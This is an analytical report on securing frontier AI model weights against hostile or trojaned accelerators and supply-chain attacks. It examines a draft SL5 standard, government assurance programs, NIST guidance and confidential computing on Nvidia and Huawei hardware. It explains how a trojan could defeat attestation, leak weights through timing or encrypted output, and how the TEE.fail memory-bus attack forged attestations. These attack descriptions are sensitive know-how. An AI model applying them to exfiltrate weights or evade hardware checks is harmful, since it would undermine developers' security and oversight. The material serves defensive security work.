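A dormant trojan would pass the draft's test, because the security features work correctly until the trigger arrives. For example, a trojan could open the accelerator's memory to the host after the host writes one particular 64-bit number to it. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. The test is better at catching problems such as a counterfeit, a chip swapped for an older model, or a vendor's mistake in the memory isolation.

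Sampling may still deter some attackers. A single altered chip in a developer's hands would be physical evidence that could lead investigators to the factory or shipper responsible. Even a 26 percent risk of that might be too much for a state that wants to use its access again. But sampling deters attackers only if inspectors can recognize a trojan in the chips they examine, and the draft's three checks probably wouldn't let them do that.

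### Inspection, authenticity and anti-tamper work

For physical inspection under SR-10, the draft suggests using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests to look for changes in the chip itself. All three are most useful against tampering after manufacture, when the attacker has to open and reseal something.

A trojan in the master design would be in every chip, so it would make more sense to look for one by studying a few chips very thoroughly. A laboratory can remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each under an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design files, though this destroys the chip. The draft doesn't rule out this method, but Thiergart and colleagues don't mention it. It would take a long time on a modern accelerator, and the developer would need design files that vendors guard closely. It would also miss a trojan that the attacker had added to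 the design files themselves, because the pictures would match.

The authenticity control, SR-11, deals mainly with counterfeits. It recommends lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the US government's Trusted Foundry program could help with some parts if the government cooperates. A chip with a trojan added at the approved factory would pass this control because it would be genuine.

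The remaining control, SR-9(1), is meant to stop trojans at their source. It requires chip providers to use anti-tamper technology during design, manufacturing and integration. Thiergart and colleagues don't name any specific technology, and a developer has no obvious way to check that an overseas factory has used it. The NIST text they build on mentions obfuscation, which makes a design harder to understand and so harder to alter. Obfuscation could also make it harder for a buyer to compare the finished chip with its design.

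### A warning about backdoors and a rule about encryptors

The draft's guidance for SR-9(1) also warns that backdoors from manufacturing can "bypass all other security mechanisms". If so, a developer would want to avoid depending on any one manufacturer. Yet the draft firmly requires different suppliers only for the encryptors on the links between sites. For other critical parts, including accelerators, it asks for diverse suppliers "where feasible", and tells developers to reduce the risk in other ways where the market offers too little choice.

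The encryptor rule follows an NSA practice called the "Rule of Two". Traffic leaving a site passes through two encryptors in sequence, each from a different manufacturer, so an attacker has to compromise both manufacturers to read it. The second encryptor still encrypts anything leaked by a backdoor in the first, and a backdoor in the second has access only to data that the first has already encrypted.

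Unlike encryptors in a row, accelerators each decrypt a share of the weights, so an attacker needs only one compromised supplier to get some of them. Suppose two suppliers each have a 10 percent chance of being compromised, independently of each other. If their encryptors are used in a row, the chance that both are compromised is 1 percent. If a cluster mixes their accelerators, the chance that at least one supplier is compromised is 19 percent. Mixing accelerator suppliers could therefore make a leak more likely, although each supplier's chips might decrypt only part of the weights.

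Mixing suppliers helps with the other two harms. If one supplier's accelerators all stop on command, the other's keep running, and a developer could run the same calculation on both kinds and compare the answers. This would take a lot of work, because the developer would have to write and maintain its training software for two kinds of chip.

The market also limits what a developer can do before 2028. Few companies make accelerators suitable for frontier training, and some of them use the same factories, so a developer that buys from two vendors may still depend on one manufacturer. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said there wasn't enough time to move the supply chain to the United States and that developers would need compensating controls instead.

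The main compensating control is the cap on outbound bandwidth. The warning about backdoors doesn't apply to this cap because the accelerator doesn't enforce it, but a few problems remain.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues doesn't require a second rate limiter from a different supplier, although a trojan in the first could remove the cap on how fast data can leave. Using different suppliers would help two rate limiters in series as much as it helps two encryptors, and each would be far simpler than an accelerator. The draft's supplier diversity rule covers the links between sites, which aren't supposed to carry the weights in bulk, but not the boundary that keeps the weights in.

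The drives that staff carry between enclaves are another weak point. In the draft's design, the accelerator encrypts its data before the host can access them. A hostile accelerator could use a key that the attacker already knows. Copies of the weights from that accelerator would look properly encrypted, but the attacker could read them after stealing a drive. The cap doesn't apply to drives, so the developer would be relying on guards and locked cases. A separate encryption device from another supplier would help here as well, but the draft doesn't call for one.

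### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the draft leaves questions open. The most important one for chips is whether accelerators that meet the requirements will exist in time. A vendor has to settle the security features before tapeout, and chips for a cluster that opens in 2028 are probably well into design already. If those chips lack a required feature, a developer could wait for the next generation or accept weaker protection, and the draft doesn't specify which to choose.

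Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether developers can stop an attacker from combining approved programs into something harmful. Even if each program is safe by itself, a compromised host could run them in an order that leaks data. Accelerators could check the order, or developers could merge the steps into fixed programs tested as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure either method is practical for research, where the work changes constantly. Even a perfect version of either would control only what an honest accelerator runs.

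Some of the controls that remain effective against hostile accelerators also need more work. Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a figure for the bandwidth cap, and they don't know how strong the rack shielding needs to be or whether an enclave should have its own rack, room or building. Where sites are spread out, shared power and cooling systems are also a concern because they might carry signals from one protected area to another.

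Thiergart and colleagues also aren't convinced that even several encryptors in a row would keep a leading state out of a long-distance connection between sites. If encryptors can't do this, training one model across several sites might become impossible, or at least very different from current practice. One idea, which they call speculative, is to carry updates between sites on drives once a day. That would send much more of the developer's most sensitive data through the one channel the cap doesn't cover.

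The two supply-chain questions on their list are how to test the systems that screen outside data for attacks on AI models, and how to keep track of that screening when a developer adds new types of data. Neither concerns hardware, so the list doesn't cover what to do about a trojan from the factory. The team may return to that question, since MATS lists research on buying hardware for an SL5 data center, and the design of simple custom components, among its current projects.

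## What do government programs and guidance rely on?

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues leaves open what to do about trojans inserted into chips at the factory. The US government has worked on this problem for more than 20 years because its weapons and communications use chips that it mostly doesn't make. Its older programs vet suppliers, test chips, or combine two commercial products so that one bad product isn't enough to expose a secret. Its guidance for AI data centers is much newer and so far contains little about hostile chips.

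### Trusted suppliers

The Trusted Foundry program began in 2004, when the Defense Department and the NSA contracted with IBM to make sensitive chips in its American factories. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, has since accredited several dozen companies as trusted suppliers. Each accreditation covers particular steps, such as design, production of the masks that carry the circuit pattern, fabrication, packaging or testing. To earn one, a supplier must document who handles the chips at every point, guard them against tampering and reverse engineering, and show that its supply is secure.

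Accrediting one step does not protect the others. A trusted factory will build a trojan inserted in the design files, and a dishonest packaging company can swap a trusted chip for another. A defense program needs accredited suppliers at every step to establish trust throughout. Even then, accreditation provides only assurance and does not contain a trojan that gets through.

Pentagon policy requires accredited suppliers only for chips designed, made or adapted specifically for military use. The accreditation program serves defense projects and other federal agencies. An AI developer that buys ordinary commercial accelerators falls outside the program, because the developer isn't a government customer and the accelerators aren't custom military parts.

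Opening the program to AI developers wouldn't help much, because its factories can't make frontier accelerators. In 2015, IBM transferred its chip factories, the government's main source of advanced trusted chips, to GlobalFoundries. In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometer process, the newest generation at the time, for financial reasons. Frontier accelerators use later generations, and nearly all of them come from Taiwan's TSMC. The US military buys only a percent or two of the world's chips, far too few to keep a leading-edge factory in business.

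### Testing chips from commercial factories

Around 2020, the Pentagon's research and engineering office began to promote a different approach, under the names "zero trust" and "quantifiable assurance". The department would buy from the best commercial factories without assuming they were trustworthy, and would collect evidence about the chips themselves. This would give it access to modern chips and address a weakness of accreditation, which is that a vetted employee in a trusted factory can also tamper with a chip.

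The evidence comes from several stages of production. Designers can sign their files so that any later change shows up. The factory can record measurements from each production step, and engineers can compare them with what the design should produce. A laboratory can then photograph the circuits of a few finished chips and compare the power use and signal delays of others with those of chips it knows to be clean. Analysts combine the results to estimate how likely it is that tampering went unnoticed.

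The most detailed public guidance covers field-programmable gate arrays, the configurable chips that RAND suggests for outside connections. The NSA published it in 2022 through the Joint Federated Assurance Center, a Pentagon network of laboratories that check hardware and software. It defines three levels of assurance based on how much harm a compromised chip could do. The factory ships these chips blank and doesn't know what circuit the buyer will load, so an attacker there would struggle to aim a trojan at a particular use. An accelerator is easier to target, because an attacker knows in advance that it will multiply weights and roughly where on the chip those weights will pass.

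Accelerators also make the measurements harder. A trojan of 1,000 transistors in a chip with 80 billion is about one part in 80 million, while the power use of good chips can differ by several percent. If the attacker changed the master design, the laboratory has no clean chip for comparison. The final estimate can reflect only the kinds of tampering that the testers thought of, so it may be least reliable against an OC5 attacker, whose methods they may never have seen.

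Britain's experience with Huawei shows how a testing program can fall short even when the vendor cooperates. From 2010, a center in England examined the Chinese company's telecoms equipment under government oversight. In 2018, its oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security, partly because the center couldn't confirm that the source code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. Two years later, US sanctions forced Huawei to look for new chip suppliers, and the British government concluded that it could no longer vouch for the company's future products. The government told operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The center dealt mostly with software, which is far easier to inspect than a chip.

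Under quantifiable assurance, test results determine whether a chip may enter a system, and the system then relies on that chip. The label "zero trust" makes this sound like containment, but it is containment only if engineers also restrict what the chip can reach.

The government is also paying to move advanced chip production to the US. In 2024, the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for defense and intelligence customers. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer that TSMC's Arizona plant had made for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, although the chips still needed packaging in Taiwan. A factory in the US is harder for a foreign state to pressure or infiltrate, but it uses much the same design files, software and foreign-made memory as one abroad.

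### Two commercial devices in place of one trusted device

The NSA has traditionally protected classified communications with encryptors built to its own specifications, which take years to design and certify. Its Commercial Solutions for Classified program lets agencies use commercial products instead, as long as they use two independent layers of encryption. The paired encryptors in the draft SL5 standard are based on this requirement, known as the "Rule of Two."

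In a typical installation, data start unencrypted on a "red" network. An inner encryptor turns them into "gray" data, and an outer encryptor encrypts them again into "black" data, which can safely cross the public internet. Each layer has its own keys, and separate authorities issue the certificates that each layer's devices use to identify one another. Stored data can be protected the same way. For example, a laptop's operating system can encrypt files before writing them to a drive that encrypts everything again.

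Agencies have to choose both products from the NSA's approved list, and independent laboratories must first have evaluated each one against published requirements. The agency also has to follow one of the NSA's blueprints, register the installation and renew the registration every year. The two layers normally come from different manufacturers, though the NSA can accept two products from one company if it decides they are different enough. The program therefore relies partly on assurance, but mainly on containment, because it still works if one of the two devices is hostile.

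The protection a second layer adds depends on how independent the two layers are. The 1 percent risk calculated for the SL5 encryptors assumed that their individual 10 percent risks were fully independent. If 2 of those 10 percentage points came from a shared cause, such as a factory that makes chips for both manufacturers, the chance that both are compromised would rise to about 2.7 percent. The NSA's diversity rules focus on who makes the product and writes its code, so they could easily miss a shared chip factory.

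Two layers of encryption also leave some gaps. A hostile inner encryptor could delay packets in a pattern, and the outer encryptor would hide their contents but not their timing. Someone watching the public line could then read a secret from the delays. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in about four minutes. The Rule of Two also doesn't protect availability, since either device can stop the traffic and a second device gives an attacker another way to do it.

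### What a Rule of Two for accelerators would need

Simply mixing accelerators from two suppliers doesn't reproduce the Rule of Two, because each accelerator still works on unencrypted weights. A closer equivalent would split each weight so that neither chip holds it. Suppose the weight is 5 and the arithmetic keeps only the last three digits of every result. The developer picks a random number, say 812, and gives it to a chip from supplier A. A chip from supplier B gets 193, because 812 and 193 add up to 1,005, which becomes 5. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, chip A calculates 2,436 and keeps 436, and chip B calculates 579. The two results add up to 1,015, which becomes 15, the correct answer. Each chip receives only a random number in place of the weight, so an attacker would need to compromise both suppliers to recover it.

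Cryptographers call this secret sharing. It would be hard to use on a frontier model because it requires exact numbers, whereas accelerators get much of their speed from rounding. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) notes that accelerators increasingly use formats as short as 8 bits.

A bigger obstacle is that a model applies other functions between multiplications. These don't work on separate shares, so either some device has to combine the results or the chips have to run a slow joint protocol. Any device that sees both the unmasked inputs and the combined outputs can calculate the weights. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, about 10,000 suitable examples would be enough, and a busy server could process that many tokens within seconds. A workable version would have to hide the intermediate results too, or send them through a small device that the developer trusts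 more than the accelerators.

A Rule of Two is easier to build against corrupted results, because a developer can run the same work on two suppliers' accelerators and compare the answers. If the answers disagree, the developer needs a third accelerator to tell which is wrong. But checked work then requires at least twice as many accelerators, while a second encryptor adds little to the cost of a network link.

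Suppliers would also have to differ at every level of the supply chain. Nvidia and AMD, for instance, both rely on TSMC, and only three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use.

### NIST's draft for AI data centers

The most recent US guidance on AI data centers is SP 800-239, a July 2026 draft from NIST. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. Guo, of NIST's computer security division, and Tomlinson, of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote the draft. NIST's control catalog also underlies the draft SL5 standard.

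Guo and Tomlinson write that malicious actors, including states, target servers, accelerators and networking gear to install backdoors, steal intellectual property or enable sabotage. They call the supply chain for AI hardware "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured", and attribute this to intense demand and short product cycles. They offer no specific remedy because the draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the supply chain, along with buildings, power, cooling and staff, to a parallel effort.

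Several of the draft's general recommendations still affect a hostile chip. One is zero trust, which here means continuously checking every user, device and request instead of trusting anything inside the network. A hostile accelerator would pass most of these checks, because it is a genuine device doing the job the developer gave it, but zero trust can still limit which other systems it reaches.

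The second idea is a hardware root of trust, a fixed component that checks software before it runs and protects keys. Guo and Tomlinson call this component "inherently trusted", so it is by definition part of the trusted computing base. It works against tampered firmware, the threat they have in mind, but is useless if the attacker altered the component itself.

The draft's clearest containment measure is a one-sentence suggestion that some high-security data centers could limit the rate at which data enter and leave. Guo and Tomlinson don't propose a specific limit or require separate hardware to enforce it. A limiter outside the accelerators would still work even if the accelerators were hostile.

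The draft also covers accidental errors that resemble sabotage. Silent data corruption happens when a processor gets a calculation wrong without reporting a fault. Guo and Tomlinson warn that many defective chips now escape manufacturing tests. A circuit designed to pass those tests should escape them more easily than an accidental fault does. They recommend software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. Redundancy works against a trojan if the second calculation runs on a chip without the same trojan. Two identical chips with the same trojan might both respond to the trigger and produce the same wrong answer.

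Guo and Tomlinson also want training to survive hardware failures through spare equipment, frequent saves and methods that recompute only the lost part of a step. These measures would contain the third harm, a chip that stops working, if only a few accelerators failed. But an attacker who could switch off every chip of one design would leave no working chips on which to resume training.

The comment period ended on September 25, 2026, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a revised version since.

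### A framework in preparation and a standard for SL3

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is also working on a broader security framework for data centers, but almost nothing about it is public. The agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held on July 22 and 23 lists a talk by Tomlinson called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework", talks on RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 Task Force's work, and a discussion session on the supply chain. The center has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

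RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), a standard published a month after the workshop, adapts 262 controls from the same NIST catalog. A developer should be able to introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. The controls address 31 types of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and are meant to defend against organized criminals and insiders.

A standard with that aim has little reason to deal with hostile accelerators. RAND's 2024 report listed 38 types of attack and gave SL3's attackers the lowest score for planting backdoors. If the 31 attack types come from that list, backdoors are probably among the seven that RAND left out. Meeting SL3 would still help a developer who later wants SL5, because it deals with insiders, whom a state would probably try to use first.

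### Current US policy

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and NIST's draft is one response. The draft is voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says the final version may end up in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, including protection against supply-chain risks and tampering.

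Rules that already bind companies deal mainly with where equipment comes from and who controls it. The alert mentions that the Federal Communications Commission has added foreign-made equipment used in data centers to its list of restricted products. From December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronics containing chips from the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) also lists foreign-investment reviews, a Justice Department program on sensitive data, and export controls among the rules that data center developers have to consider.

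All of these exclude certain companies or countries, which is a form of assurance. The exclusions reduce the danger from cheap components and from suppliers controlled by a hostile government, but they have little effect on an attacker who has recruited someone at an approved supplier in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States.

### Proposals to Washington

In his proposal for an SL5 sprint, Nevo argues for much more direct government involvement. The Commerce Department would first map each component of the AI supply chain, including shipping routes and the points where somebody could tamper with a delivery. The government would then consider lists of trusted suppliers, oversight of foreign components, domestic production of the most critical parts and a strategic reserve modeled on the petroleum reserve. Agencies would also give chip designers some of the government's anti-tamper technology,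 which the agencies have been reluctant to share.

Nevo proposes building facilities in stages. After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would run small pilot facilities that run finished models but do no large-scale training. Agencies could test individual SL5 measures there and, in an emergency, use the sites to secure a model found to be dangerous after training. RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centers, which RAND believes can be built now with proven technology, would fit this stage well. Full-scale facilities would follow, owned by the government and run with private partners, like the national laboratories.

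Starting with inference makes containment easier. A running model needs to send out only its answers, whereas training sends huge amounts of data between accelerators and involves researchers who keep changing the code. However, the first facilities would not protect weights during training, when a hostile chip could both copy and corrupt them.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, puts more weight on standards and research. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, draws on input from 21 experts. It proposes a standard that starts with current best practice and rises in stages to protection against leading states. It also asks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to appoint two new program managers, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain. Under the proposal, companies would report breaches and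 near misses to the government. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich note that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023.

Their last recommendation is to find the data center components now made in China and move their production to more trusted places. They include cables, cooling and power systems among the equipment that an attacker could alter. None of these handles unencrypted weights, but an altered power supply could pick up the electrical patterns that accelerators give off, and an altered cooling system could shut a cluster down. Accelerators mostly come from Taiwan, so moving production out of China would mainly help secure the equipment around them.

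*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, examines why existing standards fit poorly, focusing on data centers that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. Ordinary security standards assume that defenders can inspect traffic at checkpoints within the network. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between accelerators at very high speed, over links that have no point where it can be inspected. Chips, network cards and their firmware also enlarge the trusted computing base. Because there are few vendors, buyers have little power to demand changes, which is a problem for the draft SL5 standard's approach of writing security features into purchase contracts.

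FAI recommends adding to NIST's strictest set of controls instead of creating a new standard. The table sorts the main proposals by the same test as before, which assumes that an accelerator does whatever the attacker wants.

| Proposal | Source | Strategy | If an accelerator is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map the supply chain, including shipping routes | Nevo, IAPS | Assurance | No direct effect, though it may help investigators find the source |
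| Lists of trusted suppliers | Nevo | Assurance | Has already failed |
| Move component production out of China | IAPS | Assurance | Has already failed |
| Vet firmware providers | FAI | Assurance | Has already failed |
| Harden AI chips against side-channel attacks | IAPS | Containment | Fails, because the chip can leak on purpose |
| Rate limits on access to the weights | Nevo | Containment | Holds if separate hardware enforces them |
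| Isolate the network that manages the machines | FAI | Containment | Slows the spread to other machines |
| Controls on emissions from equipment | FAI | Containment | Shielding around the chip still holds |
| Protect saved copies of a model during training | FAI | Containment | Helps recovery, but the copies may already contain errors |
| Reserve of critical components | Nevo | Containment | Helps after a shutdown if the spares are clean |

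The rate limits could be the most valuable of these against a hostile accelerator, but Nevo raises them in his personnel recommendations, as protection against employees. The reserve would have to include other designs or older stock, because spares from the same production run as the failed chips would probably have the same trojan.

### Britain and Europe

No British or EU document seems to set a standard for AI data centers that must withstand attacks by leading states. The closest European text is TS 104 033, a specification for platforms that host AI applications, published by the European standards body ETSI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), it requires support for secure boot, which checks that a machine's software is unaltered before running it. It also calls for isolation between customers who share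 an accelerator, and for decryption tied to particular hardware.

These features rely on the accelerator and the server behaving correctly, so a hostile accelerator could defeat them. The requirement to support resuming training after a failure or a cyberattack doesn't rely on any single chip, so it helps if a chip stops working. Help Net Security also describes a "Model Bill of Materials", a verifiable record of how a model was developed and trained, but this record doesn't trace the hardware.

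Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes a Cyber Assessment Framework for organizations that provide essential services. It lists outcomes they should achieve, including a good understanding of the risks from their suppliers, and leaves the methods open. At the NIST workshop, Tom Green of the University of Bristol spoke about adopting it for a leading AI supercomputer. The framework requires assurance about suppliers, but it doesn't require an organization to assume that its processors are malicious.

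Developers can sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to define which attackers their security should stop. It names insiders and non-state outside attackers, and leaves each developer to decide which others to expect. Whether a developer's security has to address tampered chips therefore depends largely on whether the developer expects a state to target it.

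## Does confidential computing help if the accelerator is compromised?

RAND recommends confidential computing at SL4, and Thiergart and colleagues base most of their accelerator requirements on it. It processes data in a protected area of the hardware, often called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operating system and administrators can't see inside. It also includes attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about its identity and the code it is running. The owner of the weights can check this statement remotely before sending any secrets.

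### One session, step by step

When a developer runs its model on Nvidia accelerators rented from a cloud company, the accelerators can't protect the weights by themselves. They need a host processor, typically from Intel or AMD, that can run a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud company's software can't read it. Nvidia keeps most of the firmware closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of how this protection works by intercepting messages between the software and an H100, an accelerator from the Hopper generation.

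When the accelerator starts, Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, supplies the accelerator's firmware. The driver puts the firmware in unprotected memory, where a hostile host could alter it, so a security processor on the chip checks Nvidia's signature and refuses anything altered. On some boards, a separate controller made by Microchip also checks the security processor's firmware. This protection depends on Nvidia keeping its signing key secret and on the checking circuits working as designed.

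The accelerator then has to prove that it is a genuine Nvidia chip running the correct firmware. The factory burns a unique secret key into each chip, and Nvidia issues a certificate for that key. The chip combines the secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, which it uses to sign an attestation report containing up to 64 measurements. A measurement is a short fingerprint of a piece of software that changes completely if anybody alters the software. Software in the virtual machine follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and checks with an Nvidia service whether any have been withdrawn. It then compares the measurements with the correct values, downloaded from another Nvidia service. The developer has to trust that nobody copied the chip's secret at the factory, that Nvidia publishes the right values, and that the chip reports its measurements correctly.

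The weights are still encrypted at this point. In the workflow in Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the virtual machine sends the evidence to a key broker, a service outside the machine. If the evidence passes, the broker sends back the key to the weights. The trusted computing base therefore includes the broker and anyone who can edit its rules. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's cloud administrator account. By making one change to the key service's policy, the attacker could decrypt the weights without attacking the protected hardware.

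Next, the virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again with keys that it and the accelerator set up at the start of the session. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100, for different routes and directions. The accelerator fetches the encrypted weights from a shared buffer and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory, which a hardware firewall hides from the host. Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall by reading all the addresses, roughly four million, through which a host can query the chip's control registers. With the protection on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned another value. Nvidia hasn't published what the registers do, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the exceptions matter. The developer has to trust the firewall, the decryption circuits and the host processor that protects the virtual machine.

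The accelerator multiplies the unencrypted weights by the inputs, so the weights stay secret only if every circuit they pass through and the memory mounted beside the chip behave as designed.

The accelerator's copy engines encrypt the model's answer before it leaves the chip. The hardware stops the computing circuits from accessing memory outside the protected region, so the answer can reach the host only through a copy engine. The developer has to trust both the copy engines and the circuits that enforce this rule.

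### What the protection stops

If all those parts work, a cloud administrator with full control of the host sees only encrypted data, and so does anyone who taps the connection between the host processor and the accelerator. Replaying an old message also fails, because both ends count messages and reject any that are out of sequence. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that the accelerator blocks the server's management controller from accessing customer data and gives it only basic information about the card's health.

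Confidential computing leaks some information even when the accelerator is uncompromised. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypted the contents of commands but left much of the accompanying metadata readable. A hostile host could use this to follow the status of commands, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them. Timing also revealed something about the size of large memory transfers. Neither problem exposed weights directly, and they reported their findings to Nvidia. Confidential computing doesn't protect availability, because whoever runs the host can always switch it off.

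### Why a hostile accelerator defeats it

These measures all protect against attacks from outside the accelerator. The accelerator has the session keys and the unencrypted weights, so a trojan in its memory controller could copy the weights as they pass through. The firewall and encryption would keep working, but they run on the same chip and would not stop the copying.

Attestation wouldn't reveal the trojan, because the measurements cover firmware and settings, not transistors. An accelerator with an extra circuit can run the approved firmware, measure it correctly and sign an accurate report. Its certificate would be genuine too, since the chip came from Nvidia's factory.

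A trojan could also make the chip sign a false report. Suppose the approved firmware has the fingerprint A7F3 and a malicious version has 09C2 (real fingerprints are much longer). A clean accelerator that loaded the malicious version would report 09C2 and fail the check, but a compromised one could report A7F3. Nvidia's design tries to prevent this by deriving the signing key partly from the firmware's fingerprint, so different firmware produces a different key. But a trojan with access to the secret burned into the chip could put A7F3 into the calculation and get the approved key. The signature would then be valid, and the developer could not tell from it that the report was false.

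Encryption can hide theft by a hostile accelerator, which could mix stolen weights into its encrypted output. Staff monitoring the host would see only random-looking data.

Even if the accelerator is compromised, the host processor still blocks it by default from reading the virtual machine's memory, so the two must exchange all data through the shared buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur name a malicious GPU among the threats this guards against. In Nvidia's workflow, the key that unlocks the stored weights goes to the virtual machine, not to the accelerator. A single hostile accelerator would therefore get only the weights loaded into it, although an attacker with enough altered chips could put the whole model together.

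### Taking the host out of the design

Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, still depends on the host processor, and they object that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They point to *Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design that does not depend on the host. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues built it at Huawei's research center in Zurich, with a contributor from ETH Zurich, by changing the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator.

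In Ascend-CC, the weights arrive encrypted for the accelerator, and the host only passes them along. Before decrypting anything, the accelerator removes the host's access to the memory it is about to use. It then decrypts the weights, computes, encrypts the results and gives the host access to the encrypted results. The host still sends the list of tasks, so a hostile host could add one that copies memory out. The accelerator therefore checks the tasks and their code before the model starts.

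The slowdown was 0.91 percent for a model with 125 million parameters and 0.028 percent for one with 8 billion. The largest models Dhar and colleagues list have 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the slowdown for a frontier model spread over many accelerators.

| | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Ascend-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Commercial products | Research prototype |
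| Host processor | Must be trusted | Not trusted |
| Accelerator | Must be trusted | Must be trusted |
| Where the stored weights are first decrypted | The host's confidential virtual machine | The accelerator |
| Attacks left out | Sophisticated physical attacks, denial of service | Side channels, denial of service |
| What one hostile accelerator could take | The weights loaded into it | The weights loaded into it, and any key it receives |

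Dhar and colleagues explicitly trust the accelerator, which they describe as the whole trusted computing base. That base isn't small, since it includes a control processor running a minimal version of Linux and firmware that the manufacturer signs. In the prototype, the manufacturer is Huawei, whose telecoms equipment Britain decided it could no longer vouch for. Dhar and colleagues think the approach would also work on other companies' GPUs and TPUs, but a developer would then have to trust those companies in the same way.

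The last row of the table shows a drawback of removing the host. If a one-terabyte model runs on 64 accelerators, each holds about 16 gigabytes of it. The 32-byte key to the stored weights is about 500 million times smaller, so a trojan could leak it far more easily, and the key would decrypt the whole model. Developers could reduce this risk by encrypting each accelerator's share with a different key, so that one compromised chip never receives a key to the rest.

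### What physical attacks showed

The objection about physical attacks needs some qualification. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic" physical attacks in Nvidia's threat model and leave out "sophisticated" ones. The basic category covers devices placed on the wiring between the host processor and either the accelerator or the host's memory. According to Gu and colleagues, the excluded attacks include opening the accelerator's package to probe the connections inside, which carries a high risk of destroying the chip.

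Protection for the host's memory has to come from the maker of the host processor, and Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical tampering with the memory wiring. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated such an attack, called *TEE.fail*. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they attached a device to the memory wiring of current servers that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date, and recovered the keys Intel processors use to sign attestation statements. With those keys, they could run GPU workloads outside the protected environment and still pass Nvidia's attestation.

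Intel (2025) replied that its protections still do not cover such attacks, as it had after two similar attacks on older servers, WireTap and Battering RAM. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no fix, for the same reason. Both companies had stated these limits beforehand, but a developer who relied on Nvidia's broader goal could easily have missed them. The limits also apply to the combined system, because it is only as strong as the protection its host processor provides.

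The budget falls within RAND's lowest attacker category, OC1, but the attack also requires time alone with the server, which a cloud company's technicians may well have. Confidential computing therefore protects weights much better against an operator who attacks through software than against one who opens the machine. An Ascend-CC design would avoid this particular weakness because the host's memory would hold only encrypted weights.

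The forged statements also show what an attacker can do with a signing key. The researchers had to extract one, but a hostile accelerator has its own from the day it leaves the factory.

### What newer accelerators change

Hopper accelerators send data to each other unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic for up to eight accelerators in one virtual machine, which protects against someone tapping the links. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a Blackwell accelerator also releases its session keys only after the attestation checks succeed. Neither change protects against a compromised accelerator, because the other accelerators send it data that it can decrypt.

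With a compatible host processor, a Blackwell accelerator can also skip the shared buffer and exchange data directly with the virtual machine's protected memory. This is faster, and the link is encrypted, but it removes the separation that limited a hostile accelerator in the older arrangement, unless the virtual machine tightly restricts which memory the accelerator can reach.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, widens the protected area. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia advertises confidential computing at close to normal speed across the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators. This leaves fewer connections exposed, but more chips have to be uncompromised. Nvidia also makes the host processor in these racks, so a developer would no longer have to trust Intel or AMD. Attestation of both the host and the accelerators would then depend on Nvidia, and an attacker inside the company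 might be able to subvert both.

### What Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume about chip makers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume the attacker can control everything outside the protected environment, including the host, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Inside it, they rely on the company that provides the computers, usually a cloud company, to guarantee that the hardware measures and signs correctly and that nobody has compromised its root of trust, for example by leaking the private key. A cloud company can vet its suppliers and inspect deliveries, but it probably couldn't tell whether somebody had copied a key at the chip factory.

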